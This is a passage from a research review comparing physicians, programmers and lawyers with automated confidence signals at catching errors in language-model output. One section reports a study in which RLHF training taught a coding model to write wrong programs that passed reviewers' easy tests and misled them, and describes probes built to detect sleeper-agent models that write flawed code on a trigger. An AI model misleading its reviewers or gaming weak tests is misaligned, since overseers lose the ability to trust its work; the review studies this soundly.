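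Stated confidence was poor at picking out wrong answers because it hardly varied. The median was 90 or more for every model and 100 for GPT-3.5, and the numbers came in multiples of five, so ranking answers by stated confidence produces mostly ties. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people write about confidence, including how they use numbers figuratively to exaggerate. Token probabilities were also mostly high, but when an answer was wrong, the model had often spread its probability over several answer letters, which its stated confidence did not reflect.

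The best token-probability threshold for GPT-4o rounds to 100%, so an answer at 97% counts as doubtful. Few physicians would take a displayed probability of 97% as a warning.

The researchers repeated the test on exams from India, mainland China, Taiwan and France, in English, Chinese and French. Token probability again did better than stated confidence, but on the mainland Chinese exam its score fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. They attribute this to a shortage of Chinese text in the training data of small models. Both signals tended to work better in the more accurate of the nine models.

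Despite that trend, a newer model's stated confidence may still be unreliable. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy on medical questions but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in accuracy and first in calibration. A model's confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well overall but be too high on one type of case. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked the small model gpt-4.1-nano to tell Alzheimer-type decline from depression in invented cases, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88. But the model made only seven errors in 108 trials, and five of them came from a group of nine trials in which moderate signs of Alzheimer's conflicted with signs of depression. In that group,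 the model was right 44% of the time, but its average confidence was 73%.

### Longer answers and repeated sampling

Token probability picks out wrong answers most easily when the answer is a single letter. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) had ten open models write out answers to 1,810 exam questions in eleven specialties, from cardiology to occupational therapy, with the chosen letter in brackets. The average token probability and total log-probability of the whole answer both separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, probably because the words of the explanation diluted the effect of the letter. Bentegeac and colleagues found a milder effect of the same kind even in their very short replies, where Llama 3.1-70b's AUROC fell from 0.84 for the letter alone to 0.77 for the perplexity of the reply.

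Semantic entropy did best overall. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, shuffled the options each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen. This is an easy version of the method because no model has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the models sampled words more randomly, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the ten models, got only 42% of the questions right but reached 0.87. Evidently, even a weak model's answers can vary more on the questions it gets wrong.

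Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, which is a drawback in a clinic that wants an immediate reply. For two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Testoni and Calixto tried a method that takes less computing. They counted the words and word pieces, self-directed questions, and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning. A simple regression on these three counts, fitted to questions with known answers, needed only a single response and nearly matched semantic entropy. On the less common specialties, it worked well for DeepSeek-R1-70B but helped little for s1.1-32B.

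Results also differed by specialty. Semantic entropy for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.50 in speech-language pathology. The first three figures are based on very few errors. GPT-4.1 got about 94% of the 106 psychology questions right, so it made only six or seven errors there, and it made about 15 each in cardiology and gastroenterology. The gap between cardiology and gastroenterology could easily be due to chance.

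GPT-4.1 got most of the speech-language pathology questions wrong. All ten open models scored between 27% and 35% on them, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Either the field is exceptionally hard for every model, or many of the official answers are wrong. If many of the official answers are wrong, no signal could do much better than chance.

Models were least accurate on questions about procedures and operations, and semantic entropy tended to separate right answers from wrong ones less well on harder types of question. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained further on biomedical text, was the most accurate on procedures, but semantic entropy was worst at separating its right answers from its wrong ones there. A hospital that chose its model by accuracy alone could therefore get fewer errors but find them harder to flag.

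Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, is more useful when the answers are free text. On BioASQ, a set of life-science questions, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for semantic entropy, 0.79 for P(True) and 0.68 for ordinary entropy over wordings. On trivia questions, semantic entropy scored only slightly higher than ordinary entropy, 0.79 to 0.76. The gap may be larger in the life sciences because one gene, drug or disease can have many names.

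### Specialist-level questions

A confidence signal can be used to decide when a model should look up medical documents before it answers. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 500 questions from each of three sets. The paper's main signal was the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices.

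| Question set | Options per question | Answered correctly | AUROC of the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA, US licensing exam | 4 | 72.2% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 3 to 10 | 80.8% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist level | 10 | 14.8% | 0.506 |

Retrieving documents helped most on the specialist questions, where the model's confidence did not predict which questions needed them. Retrieving documents for every specialist question raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%. The best of five corrections to the confidence signal reached an AUROC of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance.

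On a subset of 200 specialist questions, She and colleagues compared five signals. Stated confidence and three measures based on the probabilities of the options all had AUROCs of about 0.39. Agreement among repeated answers reached only 0.52, because the model tended to give the same wrong answer every time. The researchers read values below 0.5 as a sign that higher confidence goes with wrong answers. But the subset had only about 30 correct answers, and their figures for the same probability gap range from 0.39 to 0.51 in different analyses, so it is safer to conclude that the signals did no better than chance.

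The paper offers three explanations for the lower AUROC on these questions. The model may be unable to recognise when it lacks specialist knowledge. With ten options to choose from, it may put most of its probability on a plausible wrong one. Its confidence may also reflect familiarity with general medicine, which has little to do with the expert reasoning these questions require. The paper does not test these explanations separately, and its results count against the second, since MMLU-Pro questions also have up to ten options and gave the highest AUROC.

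Guesswork probably accounts for part of the failure. A model that could answer about 5% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 14.8%, and nearly two-thirds of its correct answers would be luck. No signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a perfect measure of which questions the model could answer would reach an AUROC of only about 0.68. She and colleagues reject low accuracy as an explanation because 14.8% is well above the 10% expected from pure guessing. Guessing still lowers the highest possible AUROC considerably, but it can't explain the rest of the drop, from 0.68 to 0.51.

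Guessing matters less for the five larger models they tested next, which got between 31% and 58% of the specialist questions right. For these models they tested only stated confidence. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 on the licensing exam to 0.61 on specialist questions for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 0.84 to 0.54 for GLM-5.1, and from 0.82 to 0.53 for MiniMax-M2.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, it was already close to chance on the licensing exam. This suggests that the problem persists in stronger models. However, stated confidence was also the weakest signal in the earlier exam study, and these five models' token probabilities might do better.

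Two other studies also found problems with confidence signals on deliberately awkward questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used questions that rigid reasoning tends to get wrong, and measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. Even the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident. An overconfident signal can still rank answers correctly, so this is weaker evidence against the signal than an AUROC near 0.5. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested whether signals could predict which correct answers to questions about medical images would turn wrong when the options changed. When "none of the above" was added as an extra option, the probability of the answer label predicted MedGemma-4B's failures with an AUROC of 0.81. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option,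 about 88% of the model's previously correct answers turned wrong, and the AUROC fell to 0.67 for the same signal and to 0.53 for semantic entropy.

### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might detect signs of error that the output probabilities miss. Training can help when the target is narrow. In *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a probe trained to recognise ambiguously worded medical questions did so almost perfectly, while semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62. This result is for ambiguous questions, so it doesn't show how well a probe would recognise wrong answers.

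Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise wrong answers and then changed one feature of the questions at a time. They took 500 questions from the US licensing exam and paired each with its correct answer and with one of the wrong options, so the errors were written by the exam's writers rather than generated by models. They gave these pairs to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, asked whether each answer was medically correct, and used the probes to classify the models' activations.

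On new questions from the same exam in the same textbook style, the probes' average AUROC was 0.775. When the researchers had another model rewrite the questions as a patient, a hurried clinician or a casual internet user might put them, the average fell by about 0.10, with clinical shorthand lowering it most. Training on some specialties and testing on others lowered it by only 0.03. The largest drops were on exams by other authors, at 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions on which the probes' AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.60.

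Medical content does not seem to explain the drop in performance on the Indian questions, because changing the specialty had so little effect. Question format does not explain it either, since the AUROC stayed at 0.56 when the researchers rewrote 100 of these questions as patient cases in the American style. They therefore suspect that the drop comes from how the exam's writers devised the wrong options. If so, the probe had partly learned to recognize one exam's wrong options, which would be of little use for spotting a chatbot's spontaneous mistakes.

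On 84 medical questions that members of the public had posted online, the probes picked out wrong answers better for the two larger models (AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68) than for the smaller ones (0.61 and 0.54).

The probes still did better than most of the alternatives. They scored 0.13 to 0.31 higher than average token entropy and 0.06 to 0.11 higher than agreement among sampled answers. P(True) came closer, scoring 0.04 to 0.05 below the probes on the two smaller models and almost the same on the two larger ones. It also needs no training, so for models at least that large, a probe may not be worth the effort of marking hundreds of answers.

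Mishra and colleagues found that, for one of the models, the probe's best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of writing. A threshold chosen on textbook questions could therefore flag far too many or far too few answers to clinical notes, even if the AUROC stayed high. The raw scores were also badly calibrated, with an average gap of 34 percentage points between predicted and actual accuracy, which a standard correction reduced to about 14.

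### Clinical summaries and lists of diagnoses

Most of what clinicians would want checked is prose, where a single word may be the only error in a paragraph. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) looked for unsupported statements in 100 discharge summaries by doctors and 100 by a language model. Two trained medical experts had marked every passage that the patient's hospital record did not support. These passages made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.05% in the model's. Doctors may know things about a patient that are not in the record, so unsupported statements are not always false.

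Ordinary confidence signals hardly worked on the doctors' summaries. With the medical model BioMistral-7B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.43, worse than chance, and an adapted form of semantic entropy had 0.64. The test put both signals at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the models were processing text they had not generated.

Xiao and colleagues instead ran each summary through a model twice, once with the hospital record and once without it. The record probably supports a statement if it makes the statement much more predictable, but the statement may have no basis in the record if removing it changes little. A classifier trained on this difference and hundreds of other measurements of the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the same summaries. Two passes over 100 summaries took under 20 minutes, compared with seven to eight hours for semantic entropy.

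The classifier and the paediatric clinicians both succeeded with something to check the text against. The classifier uses the source document as well as the model's uncertainty. A chatbot's answer to a general medical question has no such document unless someone supplies one.

Even a high AUROC can mean many false flags when errors are rare. The classifier's best AUROC on the model-written summaries was 0.94. If the scores of supported and unsupported tokens follow normal curves of equal width, it would catch about 70% of the unsupported tokens while wrongly flagging 5% of the supported ones. In 10,000 tokens, it would make about 143 correct flags and 490 false ones. Xiao and colleagues prefer a measure that accounts for this, the share of flags that are correct, averaged across all thresholds. On the doctors' summaries their best score was 0.60, against 0.09 for the best rival on the same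 model. On the model-written summaries it was 0.31 against 0.21, and with Llama 3.1-70B as the reader the scores were nearly equal (0.19 against 0.18). The model-written summaries contained only about 114 unsupported passages, so the scores on them are uncertain.

Wrong diagnoses are even harder to pick out, because they may fit the patient's record fairly well. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) used 392 published case reports and the lists of ten possible diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for each case in 2023. Physicians had already marked which diagnoses were correct. A separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, processed each case without its conclusion and computed the perplexity of every diagnosis on the list.

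Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43, against 133 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.67. In 88% to 91% of the lists that contained the correct diagnosis, its perplexity was below the average of the wrong ones, but a few bizarre suggestions with very high perplexities raise that average. The correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the median wrong one in 68% to 74% of these lists, and the lowest of all in only about a quarter.

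Reordering the lists by perplexity would have made them worse. GPT-4 had put the correct diagnosis first in 214 of the 340 lists that contained it, or 63%. Ranking by perplexity would have put it first in 82, or 24%. The share would have fallen from 46% to 24% for Bard and from 42% to 25% for LLaMA2.

Hirosawa and colleagues note that perplexity also depends on how common the words in a diagnosis are and whether they appear in the case report. Lower perplexity was still associated with correct diagnoses after statistical adjustment for such features. But the scoring model may have seen some of these published cases in training, so the signal could be weaker on new patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) had already warned, in the title of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", meaning that a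 diagnosis can be easy to predict as text without being likely in the patient.

### Signals and physicians at the same false-alarm rate

The equal-width assumption also lets us convert an AUROC into a catch rate and compare it with a physician's. The table gives catch rates at false-alarm rates of 5% and 14%. The second is the median false-alarm rate of the 137 Chinese general-practice trainees who judged GPT-4o's exam answers.

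| Signal | AUROC | Wrong answers caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 14% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability of GPT-4o, US licensing exam | 0.87 | 48% | 70% |
| Probes on small open models, same exam as in training | 0.775 | 28% | 50% |
| Confidence of Qwen2.5-32B, specialist-level questions | 0.506 | 5% | 14% |

The trainees caught 26% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 14%, and the same formula implies that they would catch about 10% at a rate of 5%. On licensing-style questions, token probability appears to catch more than twice as many errors as these trainees at the same false-alarm rate.

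The size of that lead depends heavily on the assumption, which doesn't fit Bentegeac and colleagues' data well. GPT-4o's token probability caught 87% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 21%, where the formula predicts 78%. If we instead draw a smooth curve through that measured point and keep the area at 0.87, the share of errors caught at a 5% false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 59%. The measured point is firmer evidence, though it too slightly overstates performance, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same questions. At the same 21% false-alarm rate, the trainees would catch an estimated third of the errors.

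GPT-4o wrote the answers in both studies, but it answered a larger share of questions wrong on the Chinese exam, which the trainees checked, than on the US exam. The trainees also read an explanation with each answer, which may have persuaded them to accept wrong answers. Some of the errors they had to find were faulty explanations of correct answers, which the probability of an answer letter cannot reveal. Experienced physicians with reference works might narrow or close the gap.

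Even this rough comparison is not possible for clinical text. The paediatric clinicians removed 82% of unsupported additions from discharge documents, compared with an estimated 70% for Xiao and colleagues' classifier, but there is no false-alarm rate for the clinicians, and their figure counts statements while the classifier's counts tokens. On specialist-level questions, a cardiologist or neurologist would need to do only slightly better than chance to beat the signals that She and colleagues tested. No one has yet measured whether specialists do better on those answers, or by how much.

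## How do programmers compare with automated signals on code?

A reader can check a program, unlike a diagnosis, by running it. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, say the core difference between code and ordinary language is that a machine has to execute code, whereas people interpret language. A programmer reviewing AI-written code can read it, test it, or consult a confidence signal.

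In controlled studies, programmers have missed about 30% to 50% of wrong code. The best automated signals seem to do better on Python and about as well on Java, though most of this comparison draws on separate studies. One experiment tested people and a signal on programs from the same model, and both did badly.

### Ten students and a probe

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in building chatbots in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. If the raters overlook certain errors, answers containing those errors earn as much reward as correct ones.

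The researchers first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of programming-contest problems with an average of 34 tests each. Then, to approximate a human reviewer, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose two because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one reviewer's verdicts and another's.

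Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs that the model wrote before and after this training. They were experienced in Python, and some had done competitive programming. The researchers had hired twenty people and dropped those who cheated or were careless. The students had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

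| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong programs caught | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The students approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often after the training, although the share of programs that were correct barely rose. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes than before. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

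Judging by the published figures, the wrong programs had become harder to tell from the right ones, so the students had not merely become more lenient. The figures are consistent with each other if about a fifth of the programs were correct and the students rejected a little under 40% of the correct ones both times. On those numbers, the students' d′ fell from about 0.86 to 0.37, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73 before the training and 0.60 after it. This estimate is rough because the acceptance rates come only from problems that both versions of the model got wrong, and because "unsure" counted as a rejection.

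The students' explanations of their verdicts show how this happened. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while some from the trained model passed all of the student's three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied less on reading the code and more on their own tests, which were the weaker check. They also contained fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure let the students see that it ignored a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests but passed all three that the students wrote.

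The automated signal was a probe that other researchers had designed to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They took the activations for two one-line exchanges, in which an assistant confirms or denies being a helpful AI, and used the difference between them as a direction. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a sleeper agent's programs. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model and added a small neural network to improve it, but even the best of many settings did little better than chance.

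A likely reason is that a sleeper agent works in two modes, one with the trigger and one without, and the probe can distinguish them. Wen and colleagues' model had no trigger, and nothing in its training gave it a separate state for writing bad code, so a probe may have had no such difference to detect. The result is therefore better evidence about probes for deliberate sabotage than about probes that learn from programs marked right or wrong.

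The experiment has other limits. The model was small even for 2024, the reviewers were ten students, and the increase in their error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two easy tests, so it isn't very surprising that it learned to pass easy tests, and a reward learned from real reviewers might have had a different effect. They answer this criticism with the correlation of 0.59. A version they rewarded only for passing every test wrote more correct programs, and the students' acceptance of its wrong ones rose far less. Developers who train coding models on thorough tests are probably closer to this second case.

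### Newer evidence on reviewers

Other researchers had noticed before Wen and colleagues that programmers are easy to persuade. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people approve verbose but flawed answers. The study compared ChatGPT's answers to software questions with those on the forum Stack Overflow.

The best recent experiment uses smaller pieces of code. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that developers review AI-written assertions about what a function should return, instead of reading the whole function. Each participant saw about ten short functions, each with an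 assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly.

The programmers caught 49.0% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. These rates correspond to a d′ of 0.62 and an AUROC of about 0.67, between the two results for Wen and colleagues' students. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took an average of 123 seconds to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

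One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion for it keeps duplicates, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it requires [1, 1] instead of the correct [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, and 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. In both cases, most programmers gave the same verdict whichever version they saw. Kaufman and colleagues picked these examples because they were extreme, but they show that programmers can score well on wrong code because they tend to reject code, even if they can't tell whether it is correct.

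Ten more programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They did well when they could match each part of the assertion to a phrase in the function's description. This method works for spotting a missing requirement but not a subtle logical slip. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

Adding an AI-written comment to explain the assertion did not improve accuracy. Comments that left out part of the assertion made programmers less accurate than complete comments did, and more confident than no comment did. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience with programming, Python or language models made a difference. But most participants had one to ten years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about veteran engineers.

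Workplace data are less alarming, but they measure missed errors only indirectly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at one company. If reviewers were letting more faulty AI-written code through, the programmers who submitted it should have had to fix more of it afterwards. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix within a week of an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. In a direct comparison of the two increases, the gap was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers call this suggestive because they could not see whether a later fix repaired the earlier change. Their figures also miss any fault that nobody found within two weeks.

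### How well do signals predict that code will pass its tests?

Researchers usually count a program as correct if it passes all of a problem's tests. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated confidence signals this way on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and the database language SQL, using two models from OpenAI and three from Google. For SQL, the researchers compared each query's output with that of a reference solution.

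Semantic entropy, the method that did best on medical exams, failed at first on code. Its AUROC on Python was between 0.50 and 0.53 for four of the five models. The model that usually groups the answers was trained on English sentences, and it put nearly all programs in one group regardless of what the programs did.

Bouchard and colleagues changed only how programs are grouped. They asked a language model whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input, and called the resulting measure functional entropy. The method uses the original program and ten further samples. If eight of the eleven programs are equivalent and the other three form a second group, the entropy is 0.59. Dividing this by the largest possible value, ln 11, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.76.

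The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average token probability of the whole program | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Entropy at the most uncertain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

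Earlier work focused on calibration. According to Bouchard and colleagues, Spiess and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities for code were better calibrated than stated confidence. In the newer results, averaging token probabilities over the whole program works poorly, while using only the most uncertain token works much better.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) attributes this to what it calls token fragility. A reader can usually recover the meaning of a sentence with one wrong word, but one flipped operator can ruin a program, and averaging uncertainty over all the tokens dilutes the signal from that operator. The paper instead averages the entropy of only the five most uncertain tokens, which reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the easier APPS problems with the open model Qwen3-14B. Across four sets of problems, entropy in the code itself had an average AUROC of 0.72, while entropy in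 the comments averaged 0.38, which means that programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct.

The Java results are harder to explain. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid boilerplate makes samples resemble each other, which leaves less disagreement to measure. A simpler explanation may be that the problem descriptions or tests are faulty, since no signal can predict the result of a faulty test. The Java problems are translations of basic Python exercises, yet all five models, strong and weak, solved only about half of them. On the Python set, which comes from programming contests, the same models ranged from 51% to 91%.

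Probes trained on programs labeled correct or wrong do far better than the one Wen and colleagues tried. In a master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on the activations of four open models and reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Python contest problems in the best setting. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) uses a more elaborate method to choose tokens and layers, but in Klassert's experiments the activations at a single token worked as well as more complex designs. Finding the faulty line was harder. When the program was already known to be wrong, the probe's three most suspicious lines included a faulty one 81% of the time at best. When correct and wrong programs were mixed, predictions for single lines were much less reliable.

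Transfer is again the weak point, as Klassert's probes lost accuracy on other kinds of task, and realistic software projects remained difficult. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, measured this loss on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built a difference-of-averages probe, like the trivia probe described earlier, and used its direction to pick the correct program out of four candidates (guessing would succeed 25% of the time). On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use common Python libraries, the best version succeeded 71% to 77% of the time when the direction came from other BigCodeBench tasks. The same version succeeded 36% to 41% of the time on three of the models when the direction came from a different set of problems, and 16% to 28% of the time when it came from AI-written tasks.

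Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that their probe was picking up incidental differences between correct and wrong programs, such as variable names. So they planted one small bug in each of a set of correct programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus. On BigCodeBench, a probe trained on these pairs of original and altered programs separated new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but it did no better at identifying programs that a model had got wrong by itself. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that their probe's success on planted flaws was a poor guide to its performance on natural ones.

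### Programmers and signals at the same false-alarm rate

Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study caught 49% of wrong assertions at a false-alarm rate of 26%. The normal-curve formulas give a rough estimate for functional entropy at the same false-alarm rate. It would catch about 81% of wrong programs on Python, where its AUROC is typically 0.86. On Java, where its AUROC is typically 0.69, it would catch about half, as the programmers did.

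This comparison is indirect because judging an assertion is a different task from judging a program. Wen and colleagues' students are a closer match for the five-token entropy signal, since both were tested on APPS problems. The students caught 70% of wrong programs before the model's RLHF training and 52% after it, with a false-alarm rate a little under 40%. At that rate, a signal with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch about 83%.

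But the programs the students checked came from a different model, and nobody measured entropy on them. Training on a reward tends to make a model strongly favour a few answers, so its token probabilities could become less informative as its programs become more convincing. Entropy's 13-point lead over the students before the training might disappear if both were tested on the same programs, and its larger lead after the training is even less certain.

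The signals are cheap, at least. Entropy over the five most uncertain tokens took 2.3 seconds per problem on short Python exercises, including the time to write the program, while the students took about nine minutes per verdict on harder problems. (Some researchers also highlight doubtful tokens for programmers, which a later section discusses.)

### Reading, running and scoring one program

One problem in Wen and colleagues' study shows how the three checks differ. People queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles each. Each person has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The task is to determine whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and always give change.

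Suppose a model writes a program that keeps count of the clerk's 25- and 50-ruble notes. For a customer with 50, it hands back a 25. For a customer with 100, it hands back a 50 and a 25, and if the clerk lacks either, it answers "NO". A reviewer might try these queues:

| Queue | Right answer | Program's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 50 | YES | YES |
| 50 | NO | NO |
| 25, 100 | NO | NO |
| 25, 25, 50, 100 | YES | YES |
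| 25, 25, 25, 100 | YES | NO |

The program passes the first four tests but fails the fifth, because the clerk could also have given change with three 25s. Few reviewers in a hurry would write that test.

A reviewer could find the fault by reading the code, but every line is correct and the fault is a missing case. As with the omissions in clinical summaries, the reader has to notice that something is absent. A reviewer who lists every way to make 75 rubles will find it at once, but one who only follows the code line by line will probably miss it.

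When a reviewer runs tests, a single failure is almost proof that the program is wrong, provided the reviewer worked out the right answer correctly, and it also gives them an example to debug with. Passing four tests is much weaker evidence that the program is right. Reviewers also tend to miss the same cases when testing as when reading, since someone who didn't think of three 25s while reading the code is unlikely to think of them when writing tests. This is how the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could work harder and still do worse.

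A confidence signal does not depend on which cases the reviewer thinks to test. If six of the model's eleven programs allow for three 25s and five do not, functional entropy will be high, and the reviewer has a reason to look further even after four passed tests. But the signal does not show which queue goes wrong, and if all eleven programs omit the same case, the entropy is zero. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) therefore measures disagreement among programs from several models, and reports that this tracks correctness better. Different models can still share a mistake, though presumably less often than eleven samples from one model.

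A second model could also judge the program, but *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that such judges overrate code written by language models more often than code written by people.

### Can tests replace both?

*Code Is More Than Text* had each model write ten tests for a problem and used the share of tests passed by its own program as a confidence signal. With Qwen3-14B, this signal had an AUROC of 0.82 on HumanEval and 0.73 on MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Combining it with token entropy and the agreement among several plans for solving the problem gave an average AUROC of 0.78 across five models, compared with 0.70 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text.

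Most of the benefit can come from the tests. For one model on MBPP, removing the tests from the combination lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.62, while removing token entropy lowered it by 0.002. The problems were easy, but the result suggests that a signal based on token probabilities may add little once someone has run a reasonable set of tests.

Bouchard and colleagues point out that a model's tests may repeat the mistakes in its program. For example, a model that omitted the case of three 25s from the program may also omit it from the tests. A programmer could check the tests first, but a test is largely an assertion about what a function should return, and Kaufman and colleagues' participants missed half of the wrong assertions.

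Even professionally written tests miss some errors. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark in which AI agents repair real issues in open-source software, and a repair counts if it passes the projects' own tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in such tests. Some never run the code that the repair changed, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python package for drawing charts. One of its functions, which fits a curve to pairs of values, mishandled missing data. The test covered only pairs with both values missing, so a repair could pass without handling pairs with just one missing.

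Expert checking did not remove the problem. Ninety-three experienced engineers helped select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's quality-controlled version, but *UTBoost* (2025) later found inadequate tests for 26 of them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems on the same tasks, in which an average of 7.8% of the repairs that passed the tests were wrong. Tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests that would reject a reasonable, correct repair only because it differs from the one the test's author had in mind.

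These mistakes affect the scores of both programmers and signals, because most of the studies above used tests to decide which programs were wrong. The AUROCs therefore measure how well a signal predicts test results, which may differ from how well it finds bugs.

Tests are also not always available. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running code when good tests and a safe place to run them exist. They see functional entropy as the fallback when a program needs a private database or software that the reviewer doesn't have. These reviewers have to rely on reading the code, and the studies so far suggest that this is when they most need a second check.

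## How do lawyers compare with automated signals on legal answers?

No published study seems to have compared practising lawyers with a confidence signal at checking the same legal answers. There also seems to be no reliable estimate of how many errors lawyers catch unaided, so even a rough comparison like those for physicians and programmers isn't possible. The evidence consists of court records of errors that nobody caught before filing, a few tests of signals on legal text, and tests of looking up the cases an answer cites, which requires neither legal judgment nor a confidence signal.

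### Invented cases, misdescribed cases and wrong conclusions

An answer may cite a case that does not exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a litigant cited to a federal court in Nevada. A lawyer can rarely spot such a case by reading, because the name looks ordinary and nobody knows every decision, but a database search will usually expose it. An automated signal may also detect it. A model that has memorized no suitable case has to make up the name, volume and page, so it probably spreads its probability over many options and gives a different citation each time it answers.

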